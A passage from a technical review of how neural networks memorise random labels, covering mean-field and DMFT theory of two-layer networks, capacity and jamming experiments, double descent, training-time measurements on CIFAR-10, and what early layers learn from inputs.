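They also tested the numerical solution on a tiny case with 4 neurons, 100 input dimensions and 150 examples. They ran gradient descent on the simplified random model, averaged the results over 10,000 random draws, and compared the averages with the DMFT solution. The two agreed well, so the equations and the code appear to be right for that model, although the test does not check the simplification.

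### Lower bounds on the time

Montanari and Urbani also prove a bound on the second-layer weights without using DMFT or the simplified model. If the slope of the activation is bounded, then with high probability no second-layer weight exceeds a₀ + a₁t in absolute value at any time t. Here a₀ ≥ 1 bounds the initial weights, and a₁ depends on the load, the noise and the activation but not on the width.

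They combine this with their bound on the gap between training and test error, which is proportional to a²/√m for a bounded activation. The gap is then at most of order

$$\frac{(a_0 + a_1 t)^2}{\sqrt{m}},$$

so from a mean-field start it remains small, and the training error stays close to τ²/2, as long as t is much less than m^(1/4). The exponent 1/4 comes from their text of March 2025. Montanari restated the bound in August 2025 with √(d/n) in place of 1/√m, which leaves the exponent unchanged at a fixed load.

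This is much weaker than the DMFT prediction. For a network of width 10,000, m^(1/4) is 10, whereas the predicted drop comes at times in the thousands. The result is weaker because the proof allows every second-layer weight to grow at full speed from the start. In the DMFT solution, the growth rate is smaller by a factor of √m because no neuron can correlate well with noise.

For pure noise, the calculation at the beginning of this section gives a bound of the right order. It showed that

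$$\gamma(t)^2 \le \gamma(0)^2 + \frac{\alpha\tau^2 t}{2m},$$

up to small random fluctuations in the labels. Halving the null model's error requires a correlation of about τ/4 with the noise, and by Bartlett's bound γ must then be at least √α τ/(4L), with L as before. Putting the two together, the error cannot reach half the null model's value before

$$t \approx \frac{m}{8L^2} - \frac{2a(0)^2}{\alpha\tau^2}.$$

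With mean-field initialisation, the second term does not grow with m, so the training error takes a time of at least order m to fall. The argument does not assume that the neurons have equal second-layer weights or replace the network with a Gaussian model, but it gives only a lower bound on this time. The claims that the error does fall at a time of order m and reaches zero still depend on DMFT and the simulations.

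Neither bound covers the activations in the worked examples, because the slope of a quadratic or cubic function has no upper limit. For these activations, the SGD runs and the DMFT calculation are the only evidence.

### Objections to the model

The most technical objection is to the simplification behind the DMFT equations. For each training example, the network's error is a random function of all the weights. Montanari and Urbani replace these functions with Gaussian random functions that have the same means and covariances. The resulting error surface is still complicated and non-convex, but its DMFT equations are explicit.

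The approximation is more a convenience than a necessity. Montanari notes that Celentano, Cheng and Montanari proved in 2021 that DMFT describes the original network without it. Their theorem holds for any fixed period of training as the number of examples and the input dimension go to infinity together, but it does not cover periods that grow with the width. Without the approximation, the equations also contain averages over whole random trajectories, which are hard to compute. Montanari and Urbani only expect the same qualitative picture for the original network. The approximation does not seem to be a very serious problem for the timing, since the SGD runs used real activations and matched the predictions quantitatively.

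Starting all second-layer weights at the same value is a stronger restriction. It makes all neurons statistically alike, so the number of equations no longer grows with the width. The whole analysis of wide networks depends on this. In practice, people usually draw second-layer weights at random, with both signs.

For an odd activation such as the cubic one above, random signs make no difference, because flipping the sign of a_i has the same effect as reversing the vector w_i, and the reversed vector is just as random. Different magnitudes could matter, because a neuron with a larger second-layer weight turns faster and reaches a good direction sooner. The 4-neuron tests included one with starting weights of −1, −1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, and the general equations described it well, but four neurons are too few to show what the stages would look like in a wide network. The lower bound of order m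 also holds for unequal weights, provided their mean square does not grow with the width, so unequal weights could not make the plateau much shorter than that.

The Gaussian inputs have no structure, which is probably the largest difference from the experiments on photographs. For real images, the kernel eigenvalues fall off steeply, and the small ones slow part of the fit to random labels. This effect is unrelated to the second-layer weights. A long delay before an image network memorises noise could therefore come from small eigenvalues, slow growth of the weights, or both. Measuring γ during training would help to distinguish these causes.

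*A scenario for learning in overparametrized neural networks* (2025), a summary from IPhT, the French physics institute where Urbani works, describes bigger models as having a larger separation of time scales. Because the load is fixed in the theory, it supports this only when the training set grows with the model.

On a fixed dataset, extra width delays fitting much less. Montanari and Urbani also studied this case, with the second-layer weights held at 1 and few enough labels to fit at that size. Measured in units of n/d, the fitting time was again proportional to m, but n/d now stays the same at every width. A network ten times as wide therefore takes ten times as long in ordinary training time, instead of a hundred times. Even this delay arises because the output is averaged over m neurons, which makes each neuron's gradient smaller. Increasing the step size in proportion to the width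 removes the delay.

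## Measured capacity and training time in deep networks

The DMFT results cover two-layer networks on Gaussian inputs. No comparable calculation exists for deep networks on photographs, so researchers train networks of many sizes on random labels and record which ones fit the labels and how many passes through the data they need.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) made early measurements of capacity and training time, using two-layer perceptrons on MNIST digits. They replaced some of the images with Gaussian noise, which made those images' labels arbitrary, and counted the passes through the training data needed to reach 100% training accuracy. With 50,000 examples, adding neurons shortened training up to a limit, and reaching that limit took more neurons for noise than for real digits. With the width fixed at 4,096 neurons, adding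 examples lengthened training, much more steeply for noise. Arpit and colleagues explain that a new digit is partly redundant once a network has learned what digits look like, whereas every noise image is one more item to store.

### A sharp boundary on random data

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, looked for the exact point at which fitting fails. They placed points at random on a sphere, labelled each +1 or −1 at random, and trained a fully connected network large enough to fit them all. They then trained narrower and narrower networks until some errors remained after training. The smallest number of weights that sufficed to fit every example, N*, grew in proportion to the number of examples and hardly depended on the number of layers or the input dimension.

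The name comes from the physics of grains. Below a certain density, grains can avoid touching one another, and above it they jam into a solid. To make the boundary equally sharp in a network, Geiger and colleagues used the hinge loss,

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}-y_i f(x_i)\right)^2,$$

which is exactly zero once every output has the right sign and a size of at least 1/2. Networks of about 8,000 weights, trained for up to ten million steps, fitted everything at loads below 2.8 examples per weight. Above 2.9, the number of examples short of the margin jumped to about 0.75 per weight, or roughly a quarter of the training set. Few of these were actually misclassified close to the boundary. Between 2.8 and 2.9, training had still not settled when the runs ended.

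Geiger and colleagues explain the jump by counting directions in the space of weights. Gradient descent can stall at a positive loss only where the loss does not curve downward in any direction. Each unfitted example adds upward curvature along one direction, so k unfitted examples can block descent in at most k directions. The rest of the curvature comes from the curvature of the network's output, which in ReLU networks is negative in about half of all directions. The kinks in ReLU can block descent in up to a quarter of all directions. Unfitted examples must block the remaining downward directions, so a stalled network with N weights must have at least N/4 unfitted examples. A network with more than four weights per training example therefore cannot stall, because its whole training set contains fewer than N/4 examples.

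This argument is not a proof, since the share of negative directions comes partly from measurement. It is also conservative, because the networks needed only about a third of a weight per example, about one-eleventh of what the argument requires. The measured capacity of 2.8 labels per weight is close to the 2.65 that Annesi and colleagues calculated for wide ReLU tree committee machines, but the architectures differ too much for the agreement to mean much.

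The boundary also depends on how long training lasts. Geiger and colleagues found errors at every network size when they used short runs and many examples, so they could not locate a boundary. N* became proportional to the number of examples only after about a million steps.

In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) compared random data with MNIST digits labelled as odd or even. Networks needed fewer weights to fit MNIST than to fit the random data, and N* for MNIST grew more slowly than the number of examples. It may level off for large training sets, as expected if a network of fixed size can learn the rule.

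### Effective model complexity and the peak in test error

Since the boundary depends on the training procedure, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, made the procedure part of the definition. The effective model complexity of a training procedure T on data from a source D is

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\varepsilon}(T) = \max\left\{\,n : \mathbb{E}_{S\sim D^n}\left[\mathrm{Err}_S(T(S))\right] \le \varepsilon\,\right\}.$$

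The effective model complexity of a training procedure T is the largest number of examples on which T still brings the average training error down to ε or less. T includes the architecture, the optimiser and the length of training, so longer training raises the complexity of the same network. Unlike capacity, effective model complexity depends on whether training finds weights that fit the examples before it ends. Nakkiran and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and say they have no principled way to choose it.

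Nakkiran and colleagues found that test error often peaks where a network's effective complexity, the largest number of examples it can be trained to fit almost perfectly, equals the number of training examples. For example, when ResNet-18 is trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels wrong, test error falls as the network gets wider, rises around the width at which the network can only just fit the training set, and then falls again. More label noise raises the peak and moves both the peak and this threshold towards larger networks. Spigler and colleagues saw the same peak on MNIST with true labels at N*, the number of parameters at which the network can only just fit the training set. The peak disappeared when they used the lowest test error reached during training instead of the final one.

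Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that at this interpolation threshold effectively only one set of weights fits the training data, and that forcing it to fit noisy labels ruins the function on other inputs. Larger networks have many solutions, including some that fit the noisy labels with less damage.

In linear regression, the peak in test error can be calculated. Suppose that least squares fits p weights to n pure-noise labels on Gaussian inputs, choosing the smallest weights when more than one set interpolates. The excess test error over the null model, as a multiple of the null model's error, is p/(n − p − 1) if p is below n − 1 and n/(p − n − 1) if p is above n + 1. For 100 examples, this multiple is about 1 with 50 weights, 10 with 90, 11 with 110, 1 with 200 and 0.11 with 1,000. The error peaks near p = n because the sampled inputs hardly vary along some directions, and fitting noise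 along those directions takes very large weights.

A classifier trained on pure noise has a test error rate at chance on both sides of the interpolation threshold, so only a loss that penalises confident errors can peak. Morris and colleagues found that, on random strings, double descent (a fall, a rise and a second fall in test loss) occurs just where the information in the dataset begins to exceed the model's capacity.

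Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, used a stricter test to measure effective complexity on random labels. They trained each network from scratch on larger and larger samples drawn from 20 million synthetic images until it no longer fitted every image in the sample, and repeated failed runs with three more random starts. They also required the gradient to be close to zero, the loss to be stable and the loss surface to have no downward curvature, so that they would not mistake slow training for a lack of capacity. The last condition is hard for ReLU networks to meet. In the jamming experiments, about a tenth of the curvatures were still negative at the end of training, possibly because kinks in the loss surface held the weights in place.

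The number of random labels that these networks fitted grew roughly in proportion to their number of weights, but stayed well below one label per weight. The inputs probably explain part of the difference from the jamming experiments, because photographs lie closer together than random points on a sphere. Both perceptrons and convolutional networks could indeed fit more labels when Gaussian noise replaced the images. Convolutional networks fitted more random labels per weight than perceptrons or transformers, so their efficiency does not come only from suiting natural images. SGD fitted more true labels than full-batch gradient descent, but this advantage disappeared with random labels.

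### The fitting frontier on CIFAR-10

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying both network width and training set size. They used eight widths, each double the one before. The narrowest network has 2, 4 and 8 channels in its three convolutional layers and 16 neurons in the next layer, and the widest has 128 times as many of each. The five training sets range from 3,125 images to all 50,000, and each contains the smaller ones. The networks had to fit true labels, random labels, or the original labels on images of random pixels. Each run ended at 100% training accuracy or after 100 passes through the training set.

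The experiments used two training policies. The fixed policy used batches of 108 images and a learning rate of 0.01, so larger datasets required more updates per pass. The scaled policy increased both the batch size and the learning rate with the size of the dataset, up to 1,728 images and 0.16, which kept the number of updates per pass at about 29. There were 240 configurations, each run once.

The frontier is the line between the widths that fit a training set and those that do not. It is roughly straight when both width and dataset size are on logarithmic scales, so a slope s means that the required width grows as nˢ. The slopes were:

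| Task | Fixed policy | Scaled policy |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.2–0.4 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Random labels | 0.4 | 0.35–0.48 |
| Random pixels | 0.5–0.7 | 0.54–0.93 |

Most of the weights in these networks connect one wide layer to another, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights. If a network could store a fixed number of labels per weight, the slope would be 0.5. With the slope of 0.4 for random labels, 16 times as many images need about 3 times the width instead of 4. This difference is less than one step in the grid of widths, and each point is a single run, so the result is compatible with a capacity proportional to the number of weights.

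The steeper slopes for random pixels would mean that networks store fewer labels per weight as the dataset grows. That is hard to reconcile with Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' finding that noise images are easier to fit. A simpler possibility is that some of these networks had enough capacity for the labels but did not finish fitting them within 100 passes through the data. Attri and Guth report that training on random pixels was irregular and sometimes unstable.

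### Fewer presentations in larger datasets

For the timing experiment they used the network at four times the base width, which has 1,024 neurons in its last hidden layer and millions of weights. They recorded t₉₅, the first pass at which training accuracy reached 95%. Each pass presents every image once, so this is also the number of presentations per image. It followed the curve

$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}.$$

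Under the fixed policy, a was about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. The value of b was nearly the same for all three, between 72,000 and 78,000. With b = 75,000, the fitted number of presentations is:

| Training images | True labels | Random labels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 34 | 59 | 53 |
| 12,500 | 16 | 41 | 35 |
| 50,000 | 12 | 36 | 31 |

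The decrease is expected for true labels, because other pictures of dogs help a network classify a given picture of a dog. With random labels, the other examples contain no information about a given image's label. The number of presentations would stay constant if the network stored each label independently, and would rise if each stored label left less room for the others. Features shared by natural images might explain a decrease for random labels, but not for images made of random pixels.

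The result is easier to understand in updates than in passes. Under the fixed policy a pass has n/108 updates, so reaching 95% takes (an + b)/108 updates, of which b/108, about 700, does not depend on the size of the dataset. A network therefore needs about 1,700 updates for 3,125 random labels and 16,800 for 50,000, which is 10 times as many updates for 16 times as many labels. Training would produce this curve if it began with a start-up phase that served all examples at once, after which each example needed a constant number of presentations. A start-up phase would also explain why b is so similar for the three tasks. Attri and Guth do not identify a mechanism, and they present the curve only as a compact description of five points per task.

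Under the scaled policy, 700 updates would take 24 passes at every dataset size, so a start-up phase of a fixed number of updates would not make the number of presentations fall as the dataset grew. With random labels the number still fell, although it was slightly higher than under the fixed policy. This makes sense if the start-up phase depends on the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. The scaled policy takes fewer but larger steps, so each pass adds the same amount to that product under both policies.

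With random pixels, the scaled policy removed the benefit at larger sizes, and networks trained on 12,500 or more images did not fully memorise them within 100 passes. Attri and Guth attribute the weaker benefit to larger batches. But the learning rate rose with the batch size, and large steps can make training unstable, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

The decrease contradicts the result of Arpit and colleagues, who found that noise took more passes as the dataset grew. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* also points the other way. For small Transformers on random labels, the number of passes to reach 99% training accuracy was about

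$$12.07\,e^{11.1 f},$$

where f is the information in the labels as a share of the network's measured capacity. The time is about 37 passes at f = 0.1 and 3,100 at f = 0.5. On a fixed network, f grows in proportion to the dataset, so more examples mean more presentations. Competition for space may dominate when a network is fairly full, and a shared start-up phase when it is nearly empty. The network in Attri and Guth's timing experiment was probably far from full, since 50,000 random labels carry only about 166,000 bits. But the perceptrons of Arpit and colleagues also had more than three million weights for 50,000 examples, so fullness does not obviously explain their result.

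Experiments on language models suggest that a start-up phase could consist of learning how to memorise. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits, some of which appeared far more often than others. The models memorised the rarer strings later in training but needed fewer presentations of each. When all the strings were replaced with new random ones after 40,000 updates, accuracy dropped to chance but recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer model learned some of the new strings from a single presentation.

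In the one-layer models, the attention layer (which combines information from earlier positions) learned to give each string a distinct internal code, and the later layers stored the bits. When Nguyen and colleagues put the old later layers back into a model trained on new strings, it recalled the old strings at above-chance accuracy, so the attention layer had learned something that worked for any random string. Convolutional networks have no attention layer, but they might learn a similar code for images. Replacing the random images with new ones halfway through training would test this. If the networks had learned such a code, they should need fewer presentations to memorise the second set than the first.

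### Capacity measured under a time limit

A network that has not fitted its labels after 100 passes through the training data may lack capacity or may only need more time. The two are easy to confuse near the frontier, where training is slowest. Even 1,000 passes can be too few. *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which part of the labels were randomly permuted and networks were trained for up to 1,000 passes. The networks memorised CIFAR-100, but ResNet-18 did not completely memorise Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

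Training time can have a large effect on measured capacity. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, cite an earlier experiment in which language models stored 2 bits per weight after 1,000 presentations of each fact but only 1 bit after 100. They argue that many studies find capacity proportional to the number of weights because of short training and limited tuning. In their own experiments, they trained one-layer transformers to memorise random facts for up to 40,000 passes and searched extensively for the best training settings. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the smallest width sufficient to memorise them grew only as the logarithm of their number.

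This is consistent with the proportional law for the total number of weights, because the models also learn a table with one row for each entity and relation, which grows with the dataset. The weights outside the table grow only as the square of the logarithm of the dataset's size. At ordinary precision they could not hold the information in that many random facts, so most of it must be in the table. The result shows that a frontier measured in width can change shape when training is long and well tuned.

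Attri and Guth's frontier therefore measures effective complexity at 100 passes. Repeating the failed runs with 1,000 passes would show how much of its slope comes from training speed. Until then, the timing result is easier to interpret than the frontier, because the network at four times the base width fitted random labels at all five dataset sizes under both policies.

### Which predictions deep networks have tested

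The evidence best supports a capacity proportional to the number of weights. This relationship holds for random points, photographs and random strings. For random strings, Nguyen and colleagues found a capacity between 0.5 and 1 bit per weight. The constant of proportionality varies a great deal with the inputs and the training.

Experiments have not shown the large savings in weights that Vardi and colleagues proved possible for deep networks. Geiger and colleagues found that depth had no effect on random data. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that adding layers was more efficient than adding width, even with random labels, but the number of labels a network could fit still grew only in proportion to its number of weights. Gradient descent does not seem to find the very compact solutions that the proof shows exist.

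Montanari and Urbani's central timing prediction, a delay that grows with width at a fixed load, remains untested in deep networks. Arpit and colleagues and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* found that larger networks memorise faster, but they compared networks on the same dataset, where a larger network has a smaller load. Attri and Guth's grid contains networks with nearly the same number of examples per weight, such as the base width with 3,125 images, twice that width with 12,500 and four times that width with 50,000. Of these three widths, they published detailed training curves only for the largest.

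Even those curves would not settle the question, because Attri and Guth used the maximal-update parameterisation, which sets each layer's initial weights and step size so that its features change by a similar amount at every width. In a two-layer network, this amounts to mean-field initialisation with a step size proportional to the width. That step size cancels one factor of the width in the predicted training time.

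The two-layer theory does not predict the b/n term either. At a fixed width, its lower bound on the time to halve the error corresponds to a constant number of presentations minus a term proportional to 1/n, whereas the measured term is positive. This does not contradict the bound, which allows slower training, but the extra presentations for small datasets need another explanation.

None of these experiments reports how large the output weights were when the training error began to fall. Without that, one cannot check whether the error in deep networks falls only after the weights have grown, or whether the weights stop growing close to the smallest size that fits the labels. The second check would be difficult with Attri and Guth's cross-entropy loss, which never reaches exactly zero at finite weights. The weights therefore keep growing slowly after the network has classified every example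 correctly. A direct test would need a loss that can reach zero, such as the squared error or the hinge loss, and a step size that does not change with width.

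## Why test performance stays at chance, and what the network learns about its inputs

However large its output weights grow, a network that has fitted random labels can only guess on new examples. Suppose there are K classes and every label, in training and in testing, is an independent draw that gives each class the same probability. Training produces a predictor f̂, which may depend in any way on the training examples and the starting weights. The label y of a fresh input x is independent of all these, so

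$$P(\hat f(x)=y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\hat f(x)=k)\,P(y=k) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\hat f(x)=k) = \frac{1}{K}.$$

Test performance stays at chance whatever the architecture, training method or number of examples. If some classes are more common than others, a predictor can do better than uniform guessing by always choosing the most common one, but knowing the input x doesn't improve on that.

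Researchers often score such networks against the true classes of the test images, which do depend on x. The expected accuracy is still 1/K, by symmetry. If we rename the classes in the training labels, turning every "ship" into "frog" and so on, the new labels are just as likely as the old ones, and training treats all output neurons alike. The network is therefore equally likely to predict each of the K classes for any test image, and only one of them is correct.

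The 10% test accuracy is an average over many draws of the random labels, and a single run can deviate from it. If a network guessed independently on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, its accuracy would typically deviate by about 0.3 percentage points. But networks tend to treat similar images alike, so a group of similar cats may all receive the same arbitrary class. The network then gets the entire group right if that class happens to be "cat", and wrong otherwise. With G equal groups, the typical deviation is 30/√G points, which is 3 points for 100 groups and 9.5 points in the extreme case of ten groups, one for each true class. For the five CIFAR-10 networks of Zhang and colleagues, the typical deviation was 0.37 points, close to the 0.3 expected from independent guesses.

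### Squared error rises above the null model

Accuracy can't fall below chance on average, but squared error can become worse than that of the null model. Suppose the label y of a fresh example has mean zero and variance τ² and is independent of x and of the training set. Expanding the square gives

$$\text{test error} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))^2\big] = \tfrac12\left(\tau^2 + \mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]\right) - \mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)].$$

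On test data the last term is zero, because the average of y f(x) is the product of the two averages and y has mean zero. The test error is therefore τ²/2 plus half the mean squared output, so any nonzero output increases it. On the training examples the last term is not zero, because training has adjusted f to match their labels. In a large sample, only this term can bring the training error below τ²/2.

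For the two-layer model, the mean squared output depends only on γ and on the angles between the first-layer vectors. Take the lazy start from earlier, with h(z) = 0.3z + z²/2, a load of 0.5 and τ = γ = 1. The errors predicted by Montanari and Urbani for a very wide network are:

| Point in training | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After the linear part cancels | 0.75 | 0.75 |
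| End | 0 | 0.75 |
| Null model, for comparison | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The test error falls at first only because the output shrinks, then stays at 0.75 while the network fits every label. Meanwhile, the first-layer vectors turn by large angles but remain nearly perpendicular and still sum to almost zero, so the nonlinear parts of different neurons are almost uncorrelated on a fresh input. Turning the vectors changes the function the network computes but leaves its mean square output on fresh inputs at γ²(h(1) − h′(0)), which is 0.5 here. On the training inputs, the same turning moves the outputs toward the labels.

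The final test error depends on the initial scale even when the final training error does not. If the network in the same example started from γ = 2, it would also interpolate, but its test error would end at ½(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.5.

A mean-field start raises the test error less. In the earlier example with h(z) = 0.9z + z³/6, where the null model's error is 0.18, a network of width 1,000 starts with a test error of about 0.1805. The early linear fit to the noise leaves the test error about 0.0007 above the null value. After that, the test error is roughly 0.18 + γ²/12, so it stays close to the null value while γ is small and would be about 0.20 at γ = 0.5. Because γ stops growing near the interpolation threshold γ*, this network ends with nearly the smallest test error that gradient flow can reach in this model while fitting the training labels perfectly.

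Classifiers behave similarly when the loss penalises confident mistakes. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class) of 2.3. A network that gives 99% to an arbitrary class and spreads the rest evenly is right just as often, one time in ten, but has an expected cross-entropy of about 6.1.

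### Different runs give different answers

Even if the output on new images is arbitrary, it could be the same in every run. For example, every network might give a new image the label of the most similar training image, with all networks measuring similarity the same way. Two networks trained on the same random labels would then agree on new images, although both would perform at chance.

Attri and Guth tested this with 20 networks for each of their three tasks, all at four times the base width and trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set. Within a task, the networks differed only in their starting weights. To measure disagreement, Attri and Guth used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

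$$\mathrm{JSD} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} H(p_j),$$

where p_j is the list of class probabilities from network j, p̄ is the average over the M = 20 networks, and H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty. On their scale, a uniform distribution over ten classes has an entropy of 10. If all the networks are certain of the same class, the divergence is zero. If each is certain but they divide evenly among the ten classes, it is 10.

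Disagreement between the networks stayed low on both training and test images when they learned true labels. With random labels, their predictions diverged for a while during memorisation, then agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, their confidence and disagreement kept growing, while accuracy stayed near chance. The contrast between training and test inputs was even sharper with random pixels.

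This makes the shared nearest-image rule very unlikely. Attri and Guth also report that the predicted class of a test image was uniformly distributed as the starting weights varied. The symmetry argument above does not guarantee this, because it averages over fresh draws of the labels, and here the labels were fixed.

The runs with random labels were still somewhat related, however. Attri and Guth compared the measured divergence with the value expected if 20 equally confident networks chose their favourite classes independently. For fully confident networks this value is about 8.9, because 20 random choices rarely split evenly among ten classes. The divergence was close to the expected value for the random-pixel networks but lower for the random-label networks. One possible reason is that some test photographs resemble particular training photographs so closely that most networks give them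 the same label. Uneven confidence could also lower the measured value, and Attri and Guth do not treat the comparison as a test of independence.

They conclude that networks seem not to use any inductive bias (a built-in preference for some functions over others) when they memorise arbitrary labels, which is probably too strong. Disagreement between runs means that any preference is too weak to single out one function, but the result for random labels on photographs is consistent with a weak preference.

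Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, had earlier reached a similar result with a different method. They trained two copies of VGG11 from different starting weights, the deeper VGG13, and a ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, once with true labels and once with random ones. All four networks fitted both sets of labels perfectly. For each class, Gu and Tresp searched for an image that the first VGG11 assigned to that class as strongly as possible, then checked how the other networks classified it. They restricted the search to images from a separate generator trained on CIFAR-10, because networks can respond unpredictably to inputs that look nothing like photographs.

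The four networks responded almost identically when trained on true labels, despite their different designs, but even the two copies of VGG11 responded very differently when trained on random labels. The networks grew less alike as Gu and Tresp randomised a larger share of the labels. Ten further runs of VGG11 also had similar training curves with true labels and visibly different ones with random labels. Gu and Tresp suspect that training on random labels passes many saddle points, where the error surface is flat but not at a minimum, and that small differences decide which way each run leaves them.

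Their search picks out images on which one network is unusually confident, so the contrast might not have held for ordinary images. Attri and Guth found the same contrast in ordinary test photographs. Both experiments used CIFAR-10 and convolutional networks, so it is less clear how far the result extends to other data and network designs.

### What the first layer learns from the inputs

Random labels carry no information about the images, but the images still have structure. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, for instance, and some patterns vary a great deal from picture to picture while others hardly vary. A network can learn this structure even if its test accuracy stays at chance, because the argument for chance accuracy concerns only the link between what the network detects and the class names. A network might contain a perfect detector for cats and still be at chance,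 because nothing in its training links that detector to the output called "cat".

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, proved that the first layer learns something about the inputs even when the labels are random. After training, its weight vectors have the same principal components as the inputs, which are the perpendicular directions along which the inputs' variations are uncorrelated. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs with mean zero and starting weights that favour no direction.

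A mirror symmetry is enough to prove this when each component has a different variance. Take one principal component v and reverse the part of every input that lies along it:

1. The reversed inputs are just as likely as the originals, because their distribution is symmetric along v.
2. The labels remain a valid random draw, because they never depended on the inputs.
3. The starting weights are just as likely after the same reversal.
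4. If we reverse both inputs and weights, the network's outputs do not change, and each gradient step is reversed along with the weights.

Trained weights are therefore as likely as their mirror images. The reversal flips the sign of any correlation between the part of a weight vector along v and its part along another principal component. Since the symmetry also requires this correlation to stay the same, it must be zero, so the weights are uncorrelated along the same directions as the inputs. With true labels, the second step fails, because reversing part of an image may change its correct class.

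The proof works for any number of classes, any learning rate and any design of the later layers. But it describes the distribution of weights over many runs, or in one infinitely wide network, and it does not determine how much the weights vary along each component. Before training, the weights vary equally in all directions, which technically counts as aligned with any set of inputs, so the layer learns how much they should vary along each component. When Maennel and colleagues plotted the spread of the weights along each component against the spread of the inputs, the weights' spread typically rose with that of the inputs up to a point and then fell. Their informal explanation is that gradient descent moves faster along directions in which the inputs vary more, but directions with very large variation would dominate the rest, and training compensates for that.

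The alignment also appeared in networks trained on photographs, which are not Gaussian. Maennel and colleagues collected the first-layer filters of 70 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The main directions of variation among the filters resembled those of small image patches, although individual filters looked unremarkable. The same alignment appeared with true labels, probably because a patch a few pixels wide contains little information about the image's class.

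### When training on random labels helps later training

The alignment can speed up later training. Maennel and colleagues trained the convolutional network VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and then on 25,000 different images with either true or new random labels. In both cases, the second round went faster than training from scratch. They had scaled the weights back to their original overall size between the rounds, so larger weights were not the reason. With true labels, however, final test accuracy was somewhat lower than without the first round.

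To find out what carried over, they used a small network with one convolutional layer and one hidden dense layer. They replaced the filters trained on random labels with new ones drawn at random with the same covariance, which describes how much each weight varies and how the weights vary together. The new filters gave almost the same speed-up. Because these filters had no connection to individual images or labels, nearly all the benefit must have come from the covariance.

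Networks can get this benefit without random labels. Maennel and colleagues computed each layer's starting filters from the principal components of its inputs and an assumed spread along each component, then trained the network on true labels. Using these filters in all three convolutional layers of a small network raised test accuracy after 100 steps from 31% to 40%, and after 1,000 steps from 53% to 56%. This matched the result of transferring the same three layers from a network trained on random labels.

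These experiments may also help explain the start-up phase, which might be why larger random-label datasets need fewer presentations per image. A network that learns the statistics of photographs once can use them for every later photograph, whatever its label. But this does not explain the same effect with random pixels, because independent random pixels vary equally in every direction and so have no special components for the weights to align with.

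Training on random labels can also harm later learning. With a different initial scale and number of random classes, VGG16 learned the second task more slowly than it did from scratch. Maennel and colleagues trace this to the later layers, where many neurons had become so specialised that few new images activated them. Activity in these layers dropped sharply soon after the switch to the second task. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for every image receives no gradient, so it can't recover on its own, and the network has less capacity left for the new task. Widening the dense layer of a small network from 64 to 1,024 neurons reduced the harm. Across their experiments, training on random labels very often sped up learning on the second task and rarely slowed it.

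### Data augmentation gives the network more to learn

Random labels damage a network's later layers much more than its early ones. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* with a nearest-neighbour probe. They recorded one layer's activity as images passed through a trained network, then classified each test image by the true classes of the 20 training images with the most similar activity. The true classes link groups of images to class names, which random labels can't do, so the probe's accuracy reflects how well the layer groups images of the same kind.

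For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels, the probe's accuracy on the first of its four stages fell only slightly, from 36.9% before training to 34.3% afterwards. On the fourth stage, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 14.9%. To memorise the labels, the network has to group images that share only a random label and separate images that look alike.

The small loss in the first stage is compatible with the benefits that Maennel and colleagues found, because a layer can be a better starting point for training without grouping the classes any better. The probe tests whether a layer already places images of the same class close together, whereas Maennel and colleagues measured how fast a network learns afterwards.

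The picture changes completely when training includes data augmentation, which shows the network a freshly altered version of each image every time. Anagnostidis and colleagues used random crops, flips, colour changes and conversion to grey. They also blended pairs of images and mixed their labels in the same proportion. Every altered version of an image kept that image's random label. Probing the layer that feeds the final classifying layers gave these accuracies, in per cent:

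| Dataset and network | Untrained | Random labels | Random labels, augmented | True labels | True labels, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 40.6 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 83.6 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 44.3 | 15.0 | 71.9 | 83.0 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 16.6 | 5.0 | 42.7 | 50.5 | 68.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 33.4 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

All the trained networks fitted their original training images perfectly. Training on random labels with augmentation produced features far better than those of an untrained network, and not very far behind those learned from true labels without augmentation.

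The 76.2% is not the test accuracy of the network's own predictions. The network's last layers fitted the random labels, and a probe of those layers predicted the true classes no better than chance. The useful features were in the earlier layers, which had not fitted the random labels.

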